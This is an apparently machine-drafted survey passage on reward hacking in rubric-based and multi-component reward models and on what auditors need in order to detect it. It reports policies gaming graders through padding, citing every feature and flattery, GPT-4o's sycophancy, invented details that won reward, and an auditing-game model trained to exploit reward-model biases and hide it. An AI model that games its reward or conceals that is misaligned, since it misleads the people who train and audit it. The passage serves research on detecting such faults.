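A medical rubric might give 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 2 for listing side effects and 1 for clear headings. A response that meets only the last two scores 3 of 8 points, or 0.375.

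Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two ways a rubric-based reward can fail. The grader may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The training grader was either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies graded the same responses by the same rubrics, but their grades were used only for comparison.

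Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the grader had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three comparison models rejected it, so the true error rates are probably higher.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the comparison models before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
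| Wrong share of new credits, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong share of new credits, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

An auditor who checked GPT-4o-mini's grading of the untrained model's medical answers would have found it right about five times in six. By the end of training, nearly two-thirds of the new credits it gave were wrong. The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate set of health conversations with physician-written criteria. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked there at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

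The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of 53,447 wrong credits, the response met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the grader credited something the response had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related topic instead of the specific claim. An auditor can write test responses with these faults before training starts.

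### What the rubrics left out

More accurate grading did not make up for what the rubric left out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, three comparison models preferred the trained policy's response to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

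Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that a response meets by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was on criteria for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the share of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

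Anyone could have found that imbalance by reading the rubrics, which is an advantage over a single unexplained score. Writing the missing criteria is harder, because an answer can be misleading or bloated in so many ways. The evidence is also limited, because Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration once and call their explanation correlational, and the verdicts without a rubric come from language models that may be biased themselves. Better grading did cut the loss in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

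### Criteria that make up for each other

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the exploitation to adding the component scores together. In a weighted sum, a response that omits an urgent referral can recover the lost points by including reminders to stay hydrated. The paper reports that after a policy was trained this way, its score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, called coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on other physician-written criteria, called appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The appropriateness criteria include whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever," the policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

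The incentive was measurable before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about one point, so the deletion had no more effect than rewording the answer.

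They then trained policies on the same rubrics with other ways of combining the criteria:

| How the criteria combine | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria, all of which must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall judgement of the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |
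| The same, merged into a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Replacing the sum recovers 9 to 11 of the 28 lost points, so addition is part of the cause. The paper attributes the rest of the loss to the addition that remains between groups, but using a single group, which removes that addition, did no better. The comparison is imperfect because a single group often gave every response to a prompt the same reward, leaving the policy less to learn from. Still, omissions of the kind Mahmoud and colleagues describe may explain much of the remaining loss.

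The easiest rubric reward for auditors to read, a sum of separate criteria, did worst. A single overall judgement of the list did about as well as any alternative, but it doesn't give auditors a score for each criterion.

### Planted biases

In ordinary training, nobody knows the true quality of a response or which of the grader's biases the policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting biases themselves. One language model graded responses against the rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it detected a chosen feature: particular words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They logged the bonus separately, so they could see when the policy began to exploit it.

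They tested each bias on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. After training on HealthBench with a bonus for self-praise, the policy scored 36.1 on the benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before training.

Exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers. On the instruction-following data, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began at step 478. The favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 116. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern, but if it holds, the biases that a policy exploits first are also the hardest to catch with a convergent test, because a component that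 rewards a feature more common in good answers will agree with human ratings.

### Dropping criteria at random

When a rubric is fixed, a trick that satisfies a criterion such as "well organised" earns reward at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step. GPT-4o-mini graded the training responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the policy's progress on separate benchmarks.

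Without dropout, the stronger grader's medical score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. The table gives the stronger grader's scores for policies of this size.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
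|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Without dropout, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. Results were less regular for smaller policies, and dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently, because a near-duplicate left in place keeps rewarding the same trick. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the rubric before training, which developers could combine with dropout.

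None of this was visible in the training reward, which averaged about 98% on the medical prompts with or without dropout. Dropout also makes the calculation harder to check, because the formula changes at every step. But Yang and colleagues use the prompt's identifier and the step number to determine which criteria to drop, so an auditor with the code and those two values could work out which criteria counted.

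### Training against an exact grader

All these studies rely on one language model to catch another's mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task for which a program can compute the correct reward. The policy explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, such as an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, including the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can determine exactly which features settled each decision.

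A good explanation cites all the features that settled the decision and no others. The exact reward combines recall, which is roughly the share of deciding features that the explanation cites, with precision, which is the share of cited features that mattered. If three features settled the decision and an explanation cites those three plus five others, its recall is 1, its precision is 3/8 and its combined score is about 0.55.

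Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps with the exact grader and with faulty versions of it, then used the exact grader to score every result. The policy scored 0.73 before training. The table gives the average for configurations they ran twice.

| Fault in the grader used for training | True score after training | Loss compared with the exact grader |
|---|---|---|
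| None | 0.87 | |
| Misreads 5% of features as cited or not cited | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Misreads 15% | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Misreads 30% | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Has one access rule missing | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Checks only that the decision is right | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Misreading 15% of the features did far more damage than deleting an access rule. At that error rate, about 80% of explanations contain at least one misread feature. Deleting a rule changed between 2% and 10% of all decisions, depending on the rule. But the grader still usually ranked the better of two explanations higher, and this kind of training depends mainly on ranking.

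An inaccurate component resembles the misreading, and a faulty combining layer resembles the missing rule. This loose comparison suggests that auditors should worry more about components than about the layer that combines them. It is loose because the planted misreadings were random, whereas a feature extractor's errors follow patterns that a policy can learn. Leaving out the rule also happened to preserve most rankings, while wrong weights on helpfulness and safety can reverse them.

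Some faults are also much easier to notice than others. With 15% misreading, the grader scored the policy below its true scores, which would prompt someone to investigate. When the grader checked only whether the cited features were enough, the policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In one run, the grader gave the policy 0.94 on new cases when the true score was 0.67.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Padding lowered the true score in all ten runs on a second software implementation, but by 0.02 to 0.10 rather than 0.22, and none of the causes that Arunkumar and colleagues tested accounted for the difference. A language model that picked out the cited features did no measurable harm as a grader in the one run that used it (0.865). In a separate test, it ranked the worse of two explanations higher only about 9% of the time. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend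 running such a test on any grader before training with it.

### Objectives that get worse together

Even accurate components don't guarantee that every quality improves. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained small language models to solve maths problems accurately, clearly and concisely. A program can compare an answer with the known solution and count its words, so a misled grader is unlikely to explain a fall in accuracy.

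Accuracy nevertheless fell well below its peak in 19 of 30 runs while another objective improved. With a plain weighted sum, one model finished with an accuracy of 0.359, compared with 0.535 when it trained on accuracy alone. Accuracy was still far above its starting level, so the model had lost only part of what it gained earlier in training. The result depended heavily on the model, since 18 of the 19 cases came from two versions of Qwen2.5.

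Lu and Jiang derive a rule for a single small training step:

change in an objective ≈ step size × covariance of that objective with the combined score

An objective's covariance with the combined score is positive if responses with higher combined scores tend to do better on that objective. Suppose accuracy and conciseness have equal weights of 0.5, variances of 0.04 and 0.10, and a covariance of −0.06 between them. Accuracy's covariance with the combined score is 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.06 = −0.01, and conciseness's is 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.06 = +0.02. The next step therefore makes answers shorter and less accurate, and the total reward rises.

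An auditor could calculate these covariances from a training log that records every component, but some declines don't show up in them. In one instruction-following task, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness did get worse. In the maths task, accuracy almost never had a negative covariance, yet it fell from its peak. In a news summarisation task, as the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, their faithfulness to the article rose but their coverage of it fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Separate curves for faithfulness and coverage would make this obvious to a reader who could miss it in the total.

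### Does training on named attributes help?

The best evidence that named components make a reward harder to exploit comes from SMORM, which trains attribute scores and an ordinary preference score on a shared feature extractor. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that a policy judged on several attributes can't raise its total by improving helpfulness while neglecting verbosity. The rubric results count against that argument, because a large gain on one component can offset a loss on another in a sum or average.

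Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on prompts from a different source than the training data. They trained a policy on each reward model's score in one test, and used each reward model to pick the best of up to 405 responses in the other. A larger reward model, trained on data from the same source as the new prompts, then judged whether the responses had improved.

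SMORM's preference score (SMORM-F) and the average of that score with the attribute scores (SMORM-M) beat all the alternatives in both tests, policy training and picking the best of several responses. A rival method that separates length from quality got worse as policy training went on, and another that adds a text-generation task got worse as the number of responses to choose from grew. Training separate models for the two kinds of score and then combining the scores worked well for policy training, but was worse than an ordinary reward model at picking the best response. The judge was a learned reward model, so these results show resistance to exploitation only to the extent that the judge's scores reflect quality.

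SMORM-F did about as well as SMORM-M, although its final score doesn't use the attributes. The benefit seems to come from what the feature extractor learns from attribute ratings. A developer could delete the component scores after training and keep most of the benefit, so this is evidence for collecting detailed ratings but not much evidence about whether showing the scores to an auditor helps.

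### Finding the component at fault

Separate scores are more clearly useful once somebody suspects a problem, because they can reveal padding that a combined score hides. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padding policy on real access rules, it had the highest combined score of any version. Its recall was 0.965 because it cited nearly every feature, but its precision was 0.702, tied for the lowest.

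Yang and colleagues could also see where their policy had lost quality. After science training without dropout, the stronger grader passed only 41.9% of the criteria that required a comparison, against 55.9% when half the criteria had been dropped. For criteria that required an example, the gap was about four points. In both cases, though, the researchers needed an independent grader as well as the breakdown, because the training grader's component scores would have shown the gamed criteria as met.

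OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users and staff noticed the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins. When researchers compared training outputs with and without the creature words, one reward signal stood out. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

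Having a separate signal for that style made the cause easier to find and remove. But nothing in its name suggested goblins, and people found the fault only after the habit had reached the public. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, where that reward never applied. An auditor who examined the signal only where OpenAI applied it would have underestimated its effects.

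Reward signals can also cause problems when combined. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes that each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Results from offline tests and user trials looked good, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy. The only warning came from expert testers who thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

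## Do auditors find more faults when components are named?

Having a separate reward signal for the Nerdy style helped OpenAI trace the goblins, but only after users and staff had noticed them. Naming components would be more useful if it helped people find faults that nobody had noticed. The closest evidence comes from experiments comparing people who could see how a model worked with people who couldn't.

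### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, in nearly every case, the same predicted price. Some participants also saw the model's formula. In the first three experiments, the model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight.

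The formula had a visible flaw. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price. If seeing the formula helps people catch mistakes, those who saw it should have given estimates further from this prediction than those who didn't.

In the first experiment they stayed closer to it, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. The later experiments were designed to find out why they stayed closer.

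| Experiment | Participants | What changed | How much people with the formula corrected the overpriced apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Less than people without it |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Less than people without it |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | About the same |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Less without the warning, about the same with it |

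Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. People who knew the formula guessed accurately, which may have fixed a high price in their minds.

The formula helped people guess the model's output only when it had two features. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing, and their own price estimates were the least accurate. ArmoRM, by comparison, has 19 components. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found that people were best at identifying the more accurate model when they had the simplest kind of explanation, but the number of features had no detectable effect.

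### Birds with the wrong stripes

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested models that are more like a reward model with named components. Each model scored six named concepts and combined the scores in a weighted sum to choose between two answers. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to, with concepts such as "striped chest". Everyone judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

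| What people saw | Correct, emails | Correct, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

People were two to four percentage points more accurate when they saw the concepts with the model's answer than when they saw the answer alone, but the gain was not distinguishable from chance in either study. The concepts helped more on the emails that the model got wrong, where people judged 68% correctly with the concepts and 55% with only the answer. There was no reliable gain on the sparrows that the model got wrong.

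How often people corrected wrong concepts matters most for an audit. Participants who could change the concepts corrected 22% of the wrong values for emails and 33% for sparrows, but they also changed 9% and 5% of the correct values, respectively. About a third of these participants never changed anything. If those who changed nothing saw a typical share of the errors, the others corrected about a third of the wrong values for emails and half for sparrows.

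Half is a low rate for such an easy check. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which every feature was clearly visible, and seeing whether a bird has stripes is much easier than deciding whether a response deserves 0.71 for honesty. But the participants earned bonuses for classifying the birds correctly, not for finding wrong concepts, so an auditor whose job was to find them would probably look harder.

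### How far these people resemble auditors

Participants in the apartment experiments earned $1.00 to $2.50 for a short session. They judged one case at a time and couldn't test cases of their own. A professional auditor can spend weeks on a model, score thousands of edited responses and use software to sort the results.

The researchers in the apartment study worked more like auditors. They read the formula, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and designed apartments to exploit the flaw. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the formula therefore made the flaw easier to find for people who were looking for one, even though it made people who were pricing apartments more likely to overlook it.

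That advantage carries over only partly to reward models. An auditor who reads "$350,000 per bathroom" in a model of apartment prices can test it right away by adding a bathroom to an apartment's description. If the component is "0.9 × helpfulness", the auditor still has to find out which changes to a text raise the helpfulness score.

There is little evidence about experts. Bogani and colleagues describe a study by Furby and colleagues in which dermatology experts used a concept bottleneck model, but all of them could see and change the concepts, so the study can't show whether the concepts helped. Lay participants are poor stand-ins for an auditor who designs tests, but reasonable ones for an auditor who skims a dashboard of component scores, since experts can also overlook things when they see too many numbers. The experiments suggest two simple precautions for either kind of work. Auditors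 could rate a response before seeing its component scores, and software could flag unusual responses for a closer look.

### Testing a score that has no parts

A single-score reward model has no components for auditors to read, so they change one feature of a response and see how the score changes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites cancels out changes that any rewriting would cause. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

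A reward model's strong preference for a feature isn't necessarily a fault, because people may share it. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually did too, and the models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority more than half the time, and the average across all five features was 39.4%. Some of this disagreement is noise, because the majority of three people depends partly on luck when opinion is evenly divided. But the correlations also show disagreement. On average, having more of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's preference and −0.12 with people's.

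Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, the people who labelled the data chose that response 54.4% of the time, and the reward models seem to have exaggerated this slight preference. The team then trained the models further on pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was rejected. This reduced the conflict by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, but raised it slightly for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%.

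*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led RewardBench 2 at the time. It mostly used questions with known answers, which didn't require people to judge which response was better.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Make a correct maths answer much longer | An older model favours it more, while several newer ones favour it less |
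| Put "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average |
| Have the user suggest a wrong answer | Models that had ranked the right answer first now agree with the user in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases |
| Move the correct option to another place in a list | Results vary by 2% to 28% |
| Compare rewards with the writing styles of ten language models | Correlations average about 0.1 in size, but reach 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles |

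The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and some of the models ended up ranking short wrong answers above long correct ones. Anyone auditing a correction like ArmoRM's verbosity penalty should therefore test for bias toward both long and short answers, whichever bias the developer claims to have fixed.

Fein and colleagues also reduced some biases in a finished model. To find the direction for hedging, they took the difference between the average hidden states of answers with and without a hedge. They then subtracted each hidden state's component along that direction before the model computed its score. This reduced the biases related to length, hedging and position while barely changing accuracy on RewardBench 2. It didn't work for flattery, because any change that made the models agree less with wrong suggestions also made them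 agree less with right ones or did other damage.

After training, the researchers named the direction "hedging", in effect adding a named component to a model that had none. They supported the name by showing that removing the direction changed the scores as the name implies. Developers of models with named components could test each component the same way.

Some differences between reward models come from the language models they started as. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models and found significant differences along several dimensions of human value. ArmoRM also started as a general language model, and an auditor would not be able to tell from its 19 component names which values it inherited.

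### Faults that nobody had listed

Auditors who test a reward model only for length and flattery will miss any other biases. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search that doesn't start from a list of biases. A language model reads responses with their rewards and proposes features that seem to raise the reward. Other language models then add each feature to responses or remove it. The search keeps the features that raise the reward but make the response worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then proposes variations on these features and repeats the process.

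They ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading single-score reward model, using prompts on 20 topics. It produced 17 candidate faults, ten of which were confirmed on new prompts. The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. The search first tested spelling mistakes and then repeated words, but the model preferred neither. It then tested extra spaces, which raised the reward by 0.91 points on average.

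Another candidate fault, rewarding quotations that have no source, led to a more serious finding. When users asked about events that never happened, adding invented details to the response raised the reward by about 2.5 points, although the judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time.

To estimate what the search misses, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted biases, such as a bonus for opening with "Sure". The search was most likely to propose the right feature when many of the sampled responses had it and many didn't. It would therefore tend to miss rare features, including ones that a policy could later make common. The search has also covered only one family of reward models, using a language model in place of human judgement.

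In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. An explanation might be that the higher-scoring response "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". To test this explanation, a language model adds bullet points to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward, and removes them from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. The explainer learns from which of its explanations pass both tests.

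One of the three reward models they explained was FsfairX, the single-score model that supplied ArmoRM's feature extractor. These are the results on 300 new pairs of responses, with three explanations for each:

| Source of the explanations | Passed both tests |
|---|---|
| Best version of RewardExplainer | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 35.6% |
| A fixed list of general attributes, such as correctness and clarity | 21.1% |

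If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, a quarter of explanations would pass both tests by luck. Explanations using the fixed list passed no more often than that. This is some evidence against named components, because their names tend to be general in the same way as the list's attributes. The evidence is indirect because GPT-4o chose attributes from the list for each pair, whereas developers fit components to thousands of ratings. More than half of the best explanations also failed, even though any change in the right direction counted as a pass and RewardExplainer had been trained on this kind of test.

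From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences, including those for padding, polished language and repeating details from the user's question. They then trained each of the three reward models on examples in which responses with such features weren't preferred. For FsfairX, accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so the explanations account for about three of the 7.6 points gained.

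### Writing a rubric for a finished reward model

A developer could also try to have both a single-score model and a readable account of it. OpenAI's ARGO, which Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, searches for a written rubric that leads a language model to make the same choices as a reward model. The judging model stays fixed, and only the rubric changes. The search tries to minimise

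average over pairs of KL(reward model's probability that A wins, judge's probability that A wins)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two probabilities match and grows as they move apart. If the reward model gives A a 90% chance and the judge gives it 60%, the divergence is about 0.23. If the judge gives A only 10%, it is about 1.76. A second language model writes candidate rubrics and learns through reinforcement learning, based on how well each rubric performs. It also gets feedback on its earlier attempts.

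Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models trained on two groups' preferences. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for Population A put relevance and concrete results ahead of accuracy, describing usable content as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured a confident tone and accepting the user's assumptions. The rubric for Population B favoured short, exact answers and penalised false claims of having taken actions such as sending an email. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so the rubrics reflect more than a difference in taste.

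These are useful warnings. Sodhi and colleagues connect Population A's preferences to the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. In a separate test on web pages, the rubric ranked visual layout above whether the page worked, and the reward model did prefer a good-looking page with broken buttons.

However, for Population A, a judge using the rubric matched the reward model's choice only about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In 1,000 comparisons, the two would disagree on about 240. If triple spaces decided 20 of those, the rubric could leave out the preference for triple spaces and still reach 76%.

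Some of the disagreements will be near-ties that hardly matter. Others may come from the judge misapplying a good rubric. The 76% figure doesn't distinguish these from preferences that the rubric omits, which a policy could still exploit. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another also applies here.

The rubric doesn't account for all of the agreement, either. Without a rubric, a capable judge would still agree with the reward model on many pairs, since both tend to prefer correct and relevant answers. If it agreed on 70%, the rubric would add only six percentage points. Several different rubrics might also match the reward model about equally well, just as equally accurate additive models can have contradictory curves. During training, ARGO's rubrics for Population B went from strict caps on the score, to percentage weights, to leaving most of the weighing to the judge.

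An auditor should therefore treat the rubric as a list of suspicions to test. It can't serve as a specification of what the reward model rewards. To test "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies", for example, an auditor could add a small error to a response that contains a usable list and see whether it still beats an accurate response with no such list. Sodhi and colleagues also don't know whether deleting a bad criterion and training on the edited rubric would give a better policy.

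### What each approach can detect

| Fault | Reading named components | Testing the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Very low weight on safety for a medical question | The gate's output shows it | The auditor needs pairs of responses that differ in safety |
| A bias that somebody already suspects, such as length | The breakdown shows which components carry it, once a test has revealed it | Edited responses reveal it |
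| A bias that nobody suspects, such as triple spaces | No component has that name | A search may reveal it |
| A component that doesn't match its name | The auditor needs separate ratings or edited responses | The fault can't occur without names |

Testing the final score works just as well when components are named, so an auditor can do everything in the right-hand column and then use the breakdown to locate the fault. The breakdown is particularly helpful for judging the weights. But editing responses revealed nearly all the faults in single-score models described here, and names would have saved little of that work. Names may also do harm if auditors read the breakdown instead of running the tests.

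None of these studies put named and unnamed reward models through the same audit. He et al. came close by testing FsfairX, but they didn't test ArmoRM, which uses the same feature extractor. So we have no direct measurement of whether names help auditors find more faults, and the arguments on both sides rest on analogy.

The experiment would be feasible. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams investigated a language model that its developers had trained to exploit reward-model biases and hide the fact. Researchers could similarly plant faults in a reward model, for instance by adding a bonus for certain phrases to one component, and ask auditors to find them. As in the apartment experiments, everyone would get the same model and only the presentation would differ. One group would see only the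 final score, another would also see the 19 component scores labelled "component 1" to "component 19", and a third would see the same scores with the components' names.

The second group sees unnamed components for the reason McDermott gave. If it found as many faults as the third group, which sees the names, the benefit would come from the breakdown and not from the names. If the third group found fewer, the names would be misleading people. Reliably detecting a difference between finding 40% of faults with one presentation and 60% with another would take about 95 searches per group, or roughly ten auditors looking for ten faults each. In practice it would take more, because some auditors are better than others at finding every kind of fault.

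## What access and records does an audit of a reward model need?

Most tests of a reward model require more than a list of component names. Developers decide how much more to share, and each level of access lets auditors test more of the five audit claims.

### One safety component at six levels of access

Suppose a developer trains a medical assistant with a reward model that has two components, helpfulness and safety. The developer doesn't know that the safety component rewards the stock warning "please consult a doctor" more than it rewards safe advice.

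The developer states in a published description that the model gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and safety a weight of 0.4 on medical questions. An outsider can object to those weights but can't use the description to check that the model applies them or to detect the fault.

Next, the developer lets an auditor submit texts and returns the final score for each. The auditor submits two answers about paracetamol for a baby. One gives the correct dose and scores 0.70. The other gives ten times that dose, ends with the stock warning and scores 0.74. The higher score for the overdose is a serious finding, but the auditor can't tell whether the safety component scored that answer too high or its weight was too low. The auditor can also generate 100 answers to each of many questions, keep the highest-scoring ones and check whether they contain more warnings than the rest. This roughly shows what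 training on the score would do.

With component scores and weights for each text, the auditor can locate the fault:

Correct dose: 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.70

Dangerous dose with warning: 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.74

The whole gap comes from safety. The auditor can now compare safety scores with doctors' ratings, look for leakage and sample the weights. The auditor still has to trust the display, though, because a provider could return numbers that add up correctly but come from a different model.

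An auditor with the model's weights avoids that dependence, because they can recompute every number from the text. They can also test privately, so the developer doesn't learn which texts to prepare for, and they can intervene inside the network. Nadaf's software finds a direction in the hidden state for some feature, much as Fein and colleagues did for hedging, then adds increasing amounts of it and records how the reward changes. An auditor could do this with the stock warning and record how the safety score changes. Such edits can create hidden states that no real text would produce, so the auditor needs to confirm any surprising result with edited text.

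The rating data and instructions may explain the fault. For example, the developer may have told raters to mark an answer as safe if it refers the user to a professional. The component would then have accurately learned a bad instruction.

Finally, the trained policy and its training log show what the fault did. The auditor can count the warnings before and after training, delete them, and ask doctors to judge the advice that remains. For every answer scored in training, the log should contain:

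- the prompt and response
- the version of the reward model
- the component scores and weights
- the number that the training algorithm finally used.

Without that final number, the auditor can't rule out an undocumented length penalty or a rescaling of the components.

The table shows which claims about the safety component the auditor can test at each level. "Yes" means that a test is possible, though it may not be conclusive.

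| Access, including everything above it | Calculation | Meaning | Completeness | Priorities | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published description | No | No | No | Stated weights only | No |
| Final scores for the auditor's texts | No | No | No | Only through whole answers | Rough preview |
| Component scores and weights for those texts | Final sum only | Yes | Yes | Yes, on sampled prompts | Rough preview |
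| Model weights | From text to score | Yes | Yes, including tests inside the network | Yes, on any prompt | Only by training a new policy |
| Rating data and instructions | From text to score | Yes, including what raters meant by "safe" | Yes, including gaps in what they rated | Yes, including where the weights came from | Only by training a new policy |
| Trained policy and training log | Up to the reward used in training | Yes, on answers that training produced | Yes, on those answers | Yes, as applied in training | Yes |

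Outsiders can get what the lower rows describe for only a few reward models. ArmoRM, Skywork and FsfairX have public weights, and ArmoRM's developers also listed its training datasets. The companies behind the most popular assistants generally keep their reward models private. The public knows about the reward signal that favoured goblins only because OpenAI described it. An outsider can train a new policy on ArmoRM and study the result, but that wouldn't reveal which rewards shaped ChatGPT.

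### Proving where a score came from

A developer that won't release its model's weights could still prove that those weights produced a given score. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for companies that sell reward scores as a service. In its example, a marketplace pays workers according to the scores of their responses. The provider could run a cheaper model to save money, or return the score of a different response, and the worker would have no evidence of it.

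The system works in four steps:

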